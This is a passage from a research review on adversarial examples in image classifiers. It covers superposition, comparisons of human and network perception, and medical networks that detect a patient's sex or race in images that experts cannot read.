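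As with the 10,000 numbers, many tiny changes add up, but here the other 99 features may be unrelated to the one under attack. A feature for wheels could disturb a feature for whiskers just because the network stored them in overlapping directions.

Elhage and colleagues proposed a link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attack in 2022. In their toy model, a network compresses a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then tries to restore the list. As superposition set in, vulnerability rose more than threefold, closely following the number of features per dimension. Unlimited data would not remove the problem, because superposition is the best strategy for such a network when features are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition explains.

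Gorton and Lewis (2025) make a stronger claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They used the same kind of toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and trained 30 versions on data in which features were active between 10% and 100% of the time. Networks trained on rarer features stored more of them and were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples, though vulnerability dipped when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

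Gorton and Lewis also ran the test in reverse and found that adversarial training made the toy networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference in the ordinary network was twice that in the adversarially trained one. However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. They suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

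### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

If superposition causes the vulnerability, the overlaps should also predict which changes an attacker will find. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for exactly one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

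They prove that the most efficient attack from class j to class k changes each input in proportion to

vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that input and w is the direction it uses to read out a class. The attack therefore also alters evidence for classes that have nothing to do with j or k, wherever their directions overlap with those two. A standard attack program, which knew nothing of this formula, found nearly the same changes. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the match was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the program made 1,000 attempts at every attack size they tried, and all of them failed.

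Stevinson and colleagues also found an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the inputs had a strong pattern of correlation, the networks all arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. Networks can share a weakness because similar data led them to pack features in the same way, even though each input is real evidence for its own class.

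The researchers also trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on real photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. They compared how much each attack changed the score of every uninvolved class with the change predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions but only 0.16 when it had 10. The network with the 2-dimensional layer also classified poorly, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the network with the 10-dimensional layer.

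The effect sometimes persisted without the narrow layer. Many training programs apply weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Under strong weight decay, a network with 384 available dimensions used only about 6, and the correlation was 0.79. Under weak weight decay, it used about 29, and the correlation was 0.14.

Overlap between classes predicts attacks well in networks with few dimensions for their classes, and poorly in networks with many. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are of the second kind, with only ten classes to separate, typically in hundreds of dimensions, yet attacks on them succeed almost every time. Superposition might cause vulnerability in earlier layers, where features are more numerous and nobody has a full list of them, but these measurements don't test that. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

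### Does robust training reduce superposition?

Nobody can directly count the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They studied versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that approximate a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of items, the approximation was more accurate for the more robust versions. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since fewer and less crowded features should be easier to describe.

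They also found that a strong attack raised the number of active dictionary items in the last group of layers from about 126 to 351. The superposition account predicts such a rise, because an attacker would activate many features at once. But unusual inputs might activate more items for other reasons.

The main limit of this evidence is that Gorton and Lewis could compare ResNet18 networks of different robustness, but could not add or remove superposition to see whether robustness changed. They say they cannot think of any other reason for the more accurate rewriting, but robust networks might also produce less varied activity, which would be easier to summarise whether or not the features overlapped.

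A different measure gives a mixed picture. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also train sparse autoencoders, but they count features by their share pᵢ of the total activity:

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Four features with equal shares of the activity count as 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

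Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes increased F, even though it should have reduced F everywhere if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability. F rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features while the deeper ones gained many.

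This is good evidence against the claim that networks become robust by giving up superposition. It does not rule out the weaker claim that they become robust by arranging their features in less harmful ways, even while keeping more of them. Both groups also depend on sparse autoencoders to find the features, and Bereska and colleagues warn that their absolute counts vary with the autoencoder's settings.

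### Seventy features built to fail

The two accounts might be parts of one explanation. If the data contain many fragile features, ordinary training will push the network toward storing them all, and it will become crowded. Robust training would then reduce the crowding by discarding the fragile ones. Elimadi (2026) tests this idea in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, with the same toy model of 100 features in 20 dimensions.

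Elimadi built 30 of the features to be robust and 70 to be non-robust. Every feature started as either zero or a random number below 1, and the program then multiplied the robust features by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity tested. Ordinary training discarded none at the two highest levels.

The amplitudes explain much of this exactness. The attack could be as large as 10% of the average size of the whole input, which the robust features dominate. From the published recipe, this works out at roughly 0.9 to 1.4, depending on sparsity. No non-robust feature exceeded 0.2, so the attacker could change any one of them by about five to seven times its largest possible value. Dropping the non-robust features also added little to the training loss, which penalised squared errors, because all 70 together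 made up only about 0.26% of the squared size of the input.

The amplitudes do not explain everything, because ordinary training at the highest sparsity levels kept the same weak features. Their weakness compared with the attack mattered. Similarly, the second theorem of Ilyas and colleagues implies that a variance far smaller than the added 1/λ has little influence on what the robust classifier learns. Elimadi also saw adversarial training discard more features than ordinary training when all 100 features had the same amplitude, but chose the sparsity levels because they showed this difference.

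The experiment therefore shows that robust training can reduce superposition by removing features that an attack can swamp, but not that the non-robust features of photographs are of this kind. The toy network only had to copy its input, so none of its features predicted a label, and Elimadi acknowledges that the two groups only approximate the categories of Ilyas and colleagues. A more informative experiment would use amplitudes that are closer together and test whether the split remains.

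### How many dimensions a "cat" fills

A third approach is to study how much of the space of possible images a network would classify as a cat, rather than individual features. Mathematicians had already argued that adversarial examples are unavoidable when inputs have very many dimensions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that the number of dimensions matters, but that real data violate key assumptions of those arguments, so geometry alone may not be enough to explain adversarial examples.

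In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that what matters is the dimension of the network's own concepts. They define a perceptual manifold as the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples spread into, using the participation ratio:

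(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along their main directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to each class filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas the actual photographs in a class filled about 10. For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, they filled over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for the photographs. The number was similarly large for CLIP, a network that matches images to text, both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Most of the sampled images look like noise to a person.

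Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a large set must pass close to every image, so that a small change is always enough to enter it. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. For D = 3,072 and the radii they chose, this distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. That is much closer, but still far beyond a real attack. Changing every pixel value by 8 steps out of 255 gives a squared distance of only about 3.

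They also compared 18 networks of varying robustness. More robust networks had lower-dimensional classes, and random starting points were further from them. The most robust still averaged about 250 dimensions per class. Samples began to look like recognisable animals only in the lowest-dimensional classes of robust networks, such as a deer class with 80 dimensions.

This pattern challenges the idea that robust networks just ignore fragile features. If a network ignores a property of an image, it should accept any value of that property, which would make its classes wider, not narrower. Salvatore and colleagues object to Ilyas and colleagues' account on related grounds, arguing that robust networks compress the whole set of features instead of merely dropping certain ones.

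But the measurement may partly reflect the vulnerability it is supposed to explain. The samples start as random noise, which already varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify an image as a cat, the samples will stay close to the noise and still vary in nearly all of those dimensions. If the network is robust, the samples must move further from the noise and may end up more alike. High dimension and vulnerability would then occur together, whichever caused the other.

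The comparison with people is also uneven. For the networks, Salvatore and colleagues searched the space of all possible images, but for people they used only photographs from existing datasets. People would also recognise cats in drawings, in photographs with strange colours and in pictures with light noise. The set of images that a person would call a cat must therefore have more than 10 or 20 dimensions, though very probably far fewer than the same set for a standard network.

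### In the world, in the network, or both

The models of Tsipras, Ilyas and their colleagues have no hidden layer in which features could overlap, yet their classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, a network is vulnerable when its hidden layer is too narrow, and widening the layer enough removes the vulnerability without any change to the data. Either fragile clues in the data or crowding of features inside the network is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples. Neither kind of model shows how much each contributes in a real image classifier.

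The accounts have different implications for a scientist who finds that a network relies on a strange pattern. If the pattern is a weak clue in the data, it is a real regularity, and another method should be able to detect it. If it comes from crowding, parts of it may be unrelated to what the network is predicting, and a network with more room should not need them. In that case, a feature's robustness would also depend partly on how the network stores it. As Stevinson and colleagues point out, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to its other features and fragile in one that does not.

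Both accounts predict transfer, so observing it does not show which is correct. Finding the same strange feature in several networks is therefore not enough to confirm that the feature is real.

The fixed-target experiment is harder to explain by superposition alone, because the new network had to classify untouched photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain overlapping combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. This is possible, since in Stevinson and colleagues' formula an attack towards a class normally adds some true evidence for that class along with the interference. But Gorton and Lewis do not test the suggestion, and the new network would have to learn from these traces of evidence even though the visible object predicted its training labels perfectly. At present the data account explains this result more directly.

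Adversarial examples that exploit the quirks of one network fit neither account well. Crawford and colleagues found these examples unusually fragile. After random flips, crops and colour changes, 95% of standard adversarial images still misled the network, but it correctly labelled about 86% of the images built to exploit only its quirks.

A training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights more than halved the share of quirk-based attacks, to 16.2% at a limit of 3 steps out of 255. It did not make the shared patterns harder to alter, whereas adversarial training raised the average change needed to alter them from 0.38 to 1.61. This suggests that the quirks and the shared patterns have at least partly separate causes.

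## People and networks tested on the same images

Researchers often call the patterns in adversarial examples imperceptible simply because the pixel changes are small. Since 2018, several groups have tested this assumption by showing people and networks the same images. People respond slightly to some of the changes that mislead networks, but in ordinary recognition they rely largely on other features.

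### Small changes that sway people's choices

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, looked for an effect under conditions where people make mistakes anyway. Their 38 participants saw each photograph for about 65 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and then chose between two categories, such as "cat" and "dog", so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

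The researchers altered the photographs to mislead ten networks at once. They blurred each network's input roughly as the eye blurs the edges of its view, so that the attack could not depend on detail that people would miss. Pixel values changed by up to 32 steps out of 255, which people could notice, but with time to look they generally still named the original object.

As a control, some photographs carried the same alteration turned upside down. The inverted alteration was just as strong but no longer aligned with the picture, and it hardly affected networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison with the same numbers of participants. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright version, with a standardised effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.66, conventionally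 considered medium.

The upright alteration might have caused more errors just by covering important parts of the object. Another test by Elsayed and colleagues avoids this problem. They showed people, for example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and allowed only the answers "cat" and "dog". People chose the answer the image had been altered towards more often than the 50% expected by chance. Covering parts of an aeroplane would not make it look more like a dog than a cat.

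Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, in three experiments with about 390 people each. In the most informative one, people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they judged which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Their choices shifted with the question, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture.

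Across four sizes of alteration, people chose the version the networks predicted more often than chance, by 5 to 7 percentage points. When pixel values changed by at most 2 steps out of 255, about as much as in the panda example, people chose it 52% of the time, against 50% by chance (d was about 0.2 in this and the two companion experiments). A network not used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. Assuming that observers either detect the signal or guess, people detected it on about 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

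Changes this small can slightly affect people, but they may do so through a feature that people ordinarily use. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that people responded more to alterations made with a vision transformer than to those made with a convolutional network, an older design that scans an image with small filters. The transformer's alterations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges. An alteration towards "cat" may therefore include a faint trace of a cat's outline, much as the random-target training set of Ilyas and colleagues included some robust features. The attacks also targeted many networks at once, which favours patterns that networks share, so an attack that exploits a quirk of one network might not affect people at all.

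### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used images with more visible patterns. Many were "fooling images", which look like abstract designs or television static but which a network confidently labels as familiar objects. In most of their eight online experiments, people tried to guess how a machine had labelled each picture. In the first experiment, they chose between the network's label and a random one, and picked the network's 74% of the time.

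For the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was always more than 80%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this measure hides how weak the agreement was. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with at least two matches as agreeing, and half of those with one, so about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the network on even half of the pictures.

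Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the average agreement for each experiment:

| Pictures and task | People | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: network's label or a random one | 185 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images: network's first or second choice | 181 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: guess the machine's label from 48 | 161 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images: choose the best label from 48 | 174 | 10.0% | 2.1% |
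| Static-like images: match a label to one of eight | 167 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine possible answers | 164 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner: two labels | 195 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface: two labels | 368 | 59.6% | 50% |

People agreed with the network on the same 48 fooling images 74% of the time when choosing between two labels, but only 10% of the time when choosing among 48. Educated guessing can produce this pattern. Suppose a golden, rounded shape narrows the 48 labels to ten. Someone who guesses among those ten will be right 10% of the time when all 48 labels are available, but about 90% of the time when the only alternative is a random label, because that label will usually fall outside the ten. The actual two-label result was below 90%, as we would expect if some pictures gave people no useful clue. With 48 labels, agreement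 on 21 of the pictures was at or below chance.

Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation with ten of the pictures and four labels for each, so chance was 25%. When the other three labels were random, 100 people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. Agreement fell to 28.5% when another 100 people chose among labels that all suited the picture. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

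People agreed with the networks no more often when the pictures were ones that nearly all of ten networks labelled alike. When given competing labels, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance. In another experiment, with newly made static-like images, people performed at chance and did not do reliably better than chance on any single image.

These results are good evidence that people do not single out the network's label. They are weaker evidence about whether people and the network use the same features, because the researchers deliberately chose wrong labels that fitted the pictures. Someone who answered "table lamp" because of the orange curve may have used the same curve that led the network to "volcano". A person who agreed with the network on "volcano" may have noticed only the colour, while the network relied on something else.

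### Looking like a thing and looking like it is that thing

Zhou and Firestone suggest that fooling images seem stranger than they are because people make a distinction that the networks cannot express. A cloud can look like a dog without looking like it *is* a dog. Similarly, a golden blob may look more like a bagel than like a roof without looking like a real bagel. A standard classifier has no label for "resembles a bagel but isn't one" and no option for leaving an image unlabeled. It must divide 100% confidence among its fixed list of labels, so "99% bagel" may mean only that "bagel" fits much better than anything else on the list.

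This explains part of the difference, but people given the same forced choice still answered differently. In the experiments with 48 labels, the network gave almost all of its confidence to a label that people ranked only ninth or tenth on average. Zhou and Firestone point out that pooling people's answers like votes and converting them into percentages with the formula that classifiers use might also give the leading label a very high percentage. This could reproduce the network's confident answers for most of the static-like images in their own experiment, where people's most popular choice matched the network's for six of the eight, but not for most of the 48 fooling images, where it matched for only about a quarter or fewer.

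The distinction is also less helpful for altered photographs. The panda still both resembles a panda and appears to be one, and the network had "panda" among its available labels.

### Texture and shape

People and networks also differ on images that contain no hidden pattern. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. The full study had 97 participants across nine experiments.

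Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's. The share for three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

People therefore perceive texture but mostly do not use it when it conflicts with shape. They correctly identified almost all of the pictures that showed only a texture.

The networks relied on texture largely because of their training data. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects. The correct ImageNet label was still among its top five answers 70% of the time. They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On these images the patch network's score fell to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape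 rather than texture 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the same design trained on the original photographs.

### Pictures that a network treats as equivalent

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested networks without choosing a feature such as texture in advance. They recorded the activity that a photograph produced in one layer of a network. They then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced nearly the same activity in that layer, and called the result a model metamer. Later layers respond to the metamer almost as they do to the photograph, so the network gives both the same label.

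If people recognised objects by the features in that layer, they should recognise the metamer too. About 20 people in each experiment chose among 16 categories, so chance was 6.25%. They could recognise metamers from early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. They did little better than chance on metamers from the last layers of standard networks, and many of these metamers looked like noise. The result was similar for sounds, where people chose among 793 words.

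The results were much the same for networks trained without labels. Training on the repainted photographs did not help either, so texture bias cannot be the main cause. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise (partial eta squared, an effect size with a maximum of 1, was above 0.85), though they were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs.

Asking people to recognise a metamer tests shared features more directly than guessing labels does, because the metamer contains whatever the chosen layer measures in the photograph. If people fail to recognise it, those measurements are not enough for human recognition, though people may still use some of them. Feather and colleagues note, for example, that human hearing seems to use certain average properties of sound, even though speech rebuilt from those properties alone is unrecognisable.

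As with the sampled "cats" of Salvatore and colleagues, the search starts from noise, so the result may partly reflect how easy the network is to fool. That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because two networks were about equally robust, yet people found one network's metamers much easier to recognise than the other's. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31).

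Other networks usually failed on the same metamers as people did, so much of the gap comes from quirks of individual networks, not from a non-human feature that networks generally learn. But networks do share some features. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions of network activity and found some that recur across different designs and training tasks. Some of these recurring dimensions reflect the meaning of a picture.

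### The same choice for different reasons

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the reasons behind people's and networks' choices. Their task shows three objects and asks which is the odd one out, so chance is one in three. They used 4.7 million human answers about 1,854 objects. For the network, VGG-16, they calculated the similarity of each pair of images from the activity z in its last layer but one:

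similarity of i and j = zᵢ · zⱼ

The network's odd one out was the image left out of the most similar pair. The researchers then looked for a small set of dimensions that could predict the answers, and gave each object a score of zero or more on every dimension. This produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

Raters judged what each dimension represented without knowing whether it came from people or from a network. The human dimensions mostly concerned meaning, such as being an animal or food. The network's dimensions more often concerned appearance, such as being round or green, or mixed appearance with meaning. The overall correlation between people's similarity scores and the network's was 0.55.

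Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ. In one such pair, the human dimension consistently picked out animals, but the network's also gave high scores to cages and mesh and low scores to some animals. In a sizable share of cases, people and the network chose the same odd one out using different dimensions. Given a lemon, a lime and a hammer, for instance, a person might reject the hammer because it isn't food, and a network because it isn't round. Both would be right on every trial like this, so the difference would show only in a case that separates the two features, such as a lemon, a tennis ball and a banana.

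This comparison may exaggerate how differently people and networks recognise objects. People might identify a lemon by its appearance and only then judge similarity by what they know about lemons. Mahner and colleagues accept that human recognition could be mainly visual. VGG-16 is also an old network, although CLIP, a newer network trained on images and text, showed the same bias more weakly.

### Have stronger models become more like people?

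How closely networks resemble people depends on what researchers measure. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares the parts of an image that matter most to networks with the parts that people mark as important. On this measure, networks have become less like people as their ImageNet accuracy has risen. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) tests vision transformers against people's ratings of distorted photographs, and finds that larger models and models trained for longer match those ratings less closely.

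*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a network's size and design made almost no difference to how well it matched people's judgements of similarity, whereas its training data and training goal mattered much more. Errors on distorted images also suggest that training matters. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), models trained on both images and language matched people's errors most consistently, but no model matched people as well as people match each other.

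*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, November 2025) reports an odd-one-out test that used sets of three pictures, with easy and hard comparisons. When two pictures showed the same kind of thing and the third did not, many image networks agreed with the majority human answer about as often as people agreed with each other. When all three came from broadly different categories, the networks agreed with people only 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 62% agreement among people and 33% expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general-purpose model of 2025, did about as well as the better image networks or slightly better.

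The same researchers then closed this gap with further training. They fitted one network to human similarity judgements, used it to produce many human-like judgements about ImageNet pictures, and trained other networks on those. Agreement on the broad comparisons rose to 66–69%. This figure could exceed the agreement among people because the networks were compared with the majority answer, which varies less than any one person's.

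The retrained networks also did better in 32 of 40 tests of learning a category from a single example, so making them more like people did not require giving up accuracy.

Together, these results suggest that suitable training can make networks use human features, but greater size alone does not. It is harder to say which aspect of training is responsible because, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) points out, comparisons between types of model usually vary the training goal, design, data and size at once.

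### Could people learn the features?

The experiments above mostly measured what untrained people do when they first see unfamiliar pictures, not what they could do with practice. Someone who has never studied birdsong may be unable to tell two warblers apart by ear, but might learn to after a month of practice.

In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with eight static-like images, people's answers improved from the first trial to the last, with a correlation of 0.79 between trial number and accuracy. The researchers suggest that familiarity might help people decipher such images, but they describe no feedback. People could also have improved by ruling out images they had already chosen, since all eight stayed on the screen while the labels appeared one at a time.

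The reason people and networks disagree about an image also affects what people might learn. Zhou and Firestone think the panda alteration may be invisible because of the limits of human eyesight, not because people lack the concepts. If so, enlarging the pattern or increasing its contrast might help people see it. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because networks also fail when an object's colour or pose is visibly changed. In those cases people can see the change but ignore it, so they would need to learn what it predicts, if it predicts anything.

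A network's similarity to people may not be a good guide to which of its features people could learn. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found no significant relationship between how much a network relied on the same parts of an image as people did and how easily people could interpret its features. But the reported statistics imply that the study compared only about six networks, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

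A proper test of whether people can learn such a feature would train them on many labelled examples with immediate feedback, then ask them to classify new images in which no familiar feature reveals the answer. If they succeeded, they would have learned the feature, or at least something that predicts equally well. Failure would be harder to interpret, because more practice or a better display might still help. Researchers have tried something similar by teaching chess players concepts taken from a chess program.

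## Medical models that predict what experts cannot see

Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists could not, and some have taken a short course to learn how. Networks have also predicted other things from medical images that experts cannot. In some cases they seem to have found a real difference between bodies, but in others they had learned to recognise the hospital where the image was taken.

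### A patient's sex in the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients in UK Biobank, a British study of volunteers, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS.

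The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups. The AUC is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Their age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average in UK Biobank, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the mean age. Smoking was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.71.

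UK Biobank used only one model of camera, so camera type could not have revealed a volunteer's sex. The result also held in EyePACS, whose patients were mostly Hispanic and diabetic and whose clinics used several cameras. But both test groups came from the same sources as the training data, so neither tested the model at a new site.

A later model, trained only on UK Biobank, was tested on photographs from a new site, Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It classified 86.5% of the UK Biobank photographs correctly, but only 78.6% of those from Moorfields. Many of the Moorfields patients had disease in the centre of the retina. Accuracy was 85.4% among those who did not, so disease explains most of the drop.

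### Finding the difference

Poplin and colleagues made attention maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that influence a network's answer. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. However, the maps came from smaller, less accurate networks than the ones that scored 0.97. They also don't identify which property of the disc the network used, such as its size, colour or sharpness.

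Yamashita and colleagues instead measured properties that eye specialists already knew, such as the shape of the optic disc and the angles of the retinal vessels. According to a summary from UK Biobank, a combination of these properties correctly predicted sex for 77.9% of 76 men and 36 women, compared with the 68% that would be correct if everyone were classified as a man.

In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used maps only as a source of guesses, which they then tested:

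1. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.73 on new photographs from one source and 0.66 on those from another. The same design trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than chance.
2. They studied attention maps, along with photographs that a program had altered to look more male or more female to the network. The "male" versions gained vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. This led to 14 hypotheses.
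3. They measured the 14 properties in 100 new photographs. Nine differed between the sexes in the expected direction.
4. They measured those nine again in 400 more photographs and corrected for the number of tests. Five still differed.

Men's retinas had more vessel branches, more branching points and a greater total vessel length. Vessels also covered more of the upper quarter nearest the temple, and the ring around the optic disc was darker.

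These differences are small. Men averaged 351 branches and women 335, with a standard deviation of about 60 in each group. The gap is 0.27 standard deviations, down from 1.07 in the first 100 photographs. Two of the five results barely reached significance, with adjusted p-values of 0.045 and 0.048. The tests also treated the 500 photographs as independent, although they came from only 367 patients.

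The size of a difference also limits how well anyone can classify with it. If a measurement follows a bell curve in each sex and the averages are d standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the five differences were independent, they would together give a d of about 0.55 and an AUC of about 0.65. In reality they overlap, since an eye with more branches also has more branching points, so the true figure is probably lower. An AUC of 0.97 needs a d of about 2.7. The five differences therefore account for only a small part of what the network of Poplin and colleagues detected. Nor did Delavari and colleagues test whether their own network used them, for example by adding branches to a photograph and checking whether its answer changed.

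In March 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the responsible features as elusive. It also noted that networks can estimate the length of the eyeball from these photographs. Men's eyes are slightly longer on average, so part of the signal could come from eye size.

The same group has since applied its method to disease. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) used 2,967 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. They matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of damage, and their two networks predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. In healthy eyes, the maps had highlighted much the same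 structures in both sexes. Diabetic eye disease may therefore develop differently in men and women, but nobody has yet tested this hypothesis by measuring and retesting the features, as the earlier study did.

### Teaching people to see it

In the 2023 study, Delavari and colleagues also trained 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. For each question, participants saw a photograph of a man's retina beside one of a woman's and had to pick the man's. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the novices 52.0%, which is no better than guessing.

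The training took about 15 minutes. Participants saw a short presentation on the newly found differences, then practised on 50 pairs and learned the right answer after each one. In a final test without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the novices 66.2%.

With pairs like these, the percentage of right answers is directly comparable to an AUC, so people did roughly as well as the network that inspired the hypotheses but far worse than the one that scored 0.97. Their score is close to the score achievable from the five measured differences. But every participant received both the explanation and the practice, so the experiment does not show which helped.

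At least part of this non-human feature was therefore visible all along, but people had not used it. Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to an earlier study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, in which novices matched professionals after being told what to look for. The rest of the signal might be just as easy to learn if someone could identify it, or it might be too faint or complicated for people to see.

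### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally believe this is almost impossible to tell from an X-ray. The researchers define race as a social rather than biological category, so a network can predict it only through something that correlates with it.

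They used three large American collections of chest X-rays and tested many possible explanations. These are some of the scores for recognising Black patients:

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the same collection | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
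| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-rays, after training on data with equal rates of disease | 0.75 |

None of the familiar differences between patients predicted race nearly as well as the X-rays themselves. Gichoya and colleagues do not explain the drop to 0.75 in the last row. Disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest, or the model may have done worse only because balancing the data left fewer images for training.

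The signal also survived severe damage to the images. Networks trained on images filtered to keep only fine detail remained accurate even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Networks did better than chance on images of only 4 by 4 pixels. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. When the researchers covered the regions that attention maps had highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

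These tests rule out a local mark, such as a label in one corner, but they do not show that the signal comes from the body. The way a machine exposes and processes an X-ray can also affect the whole image.

### How the X-ray was taken

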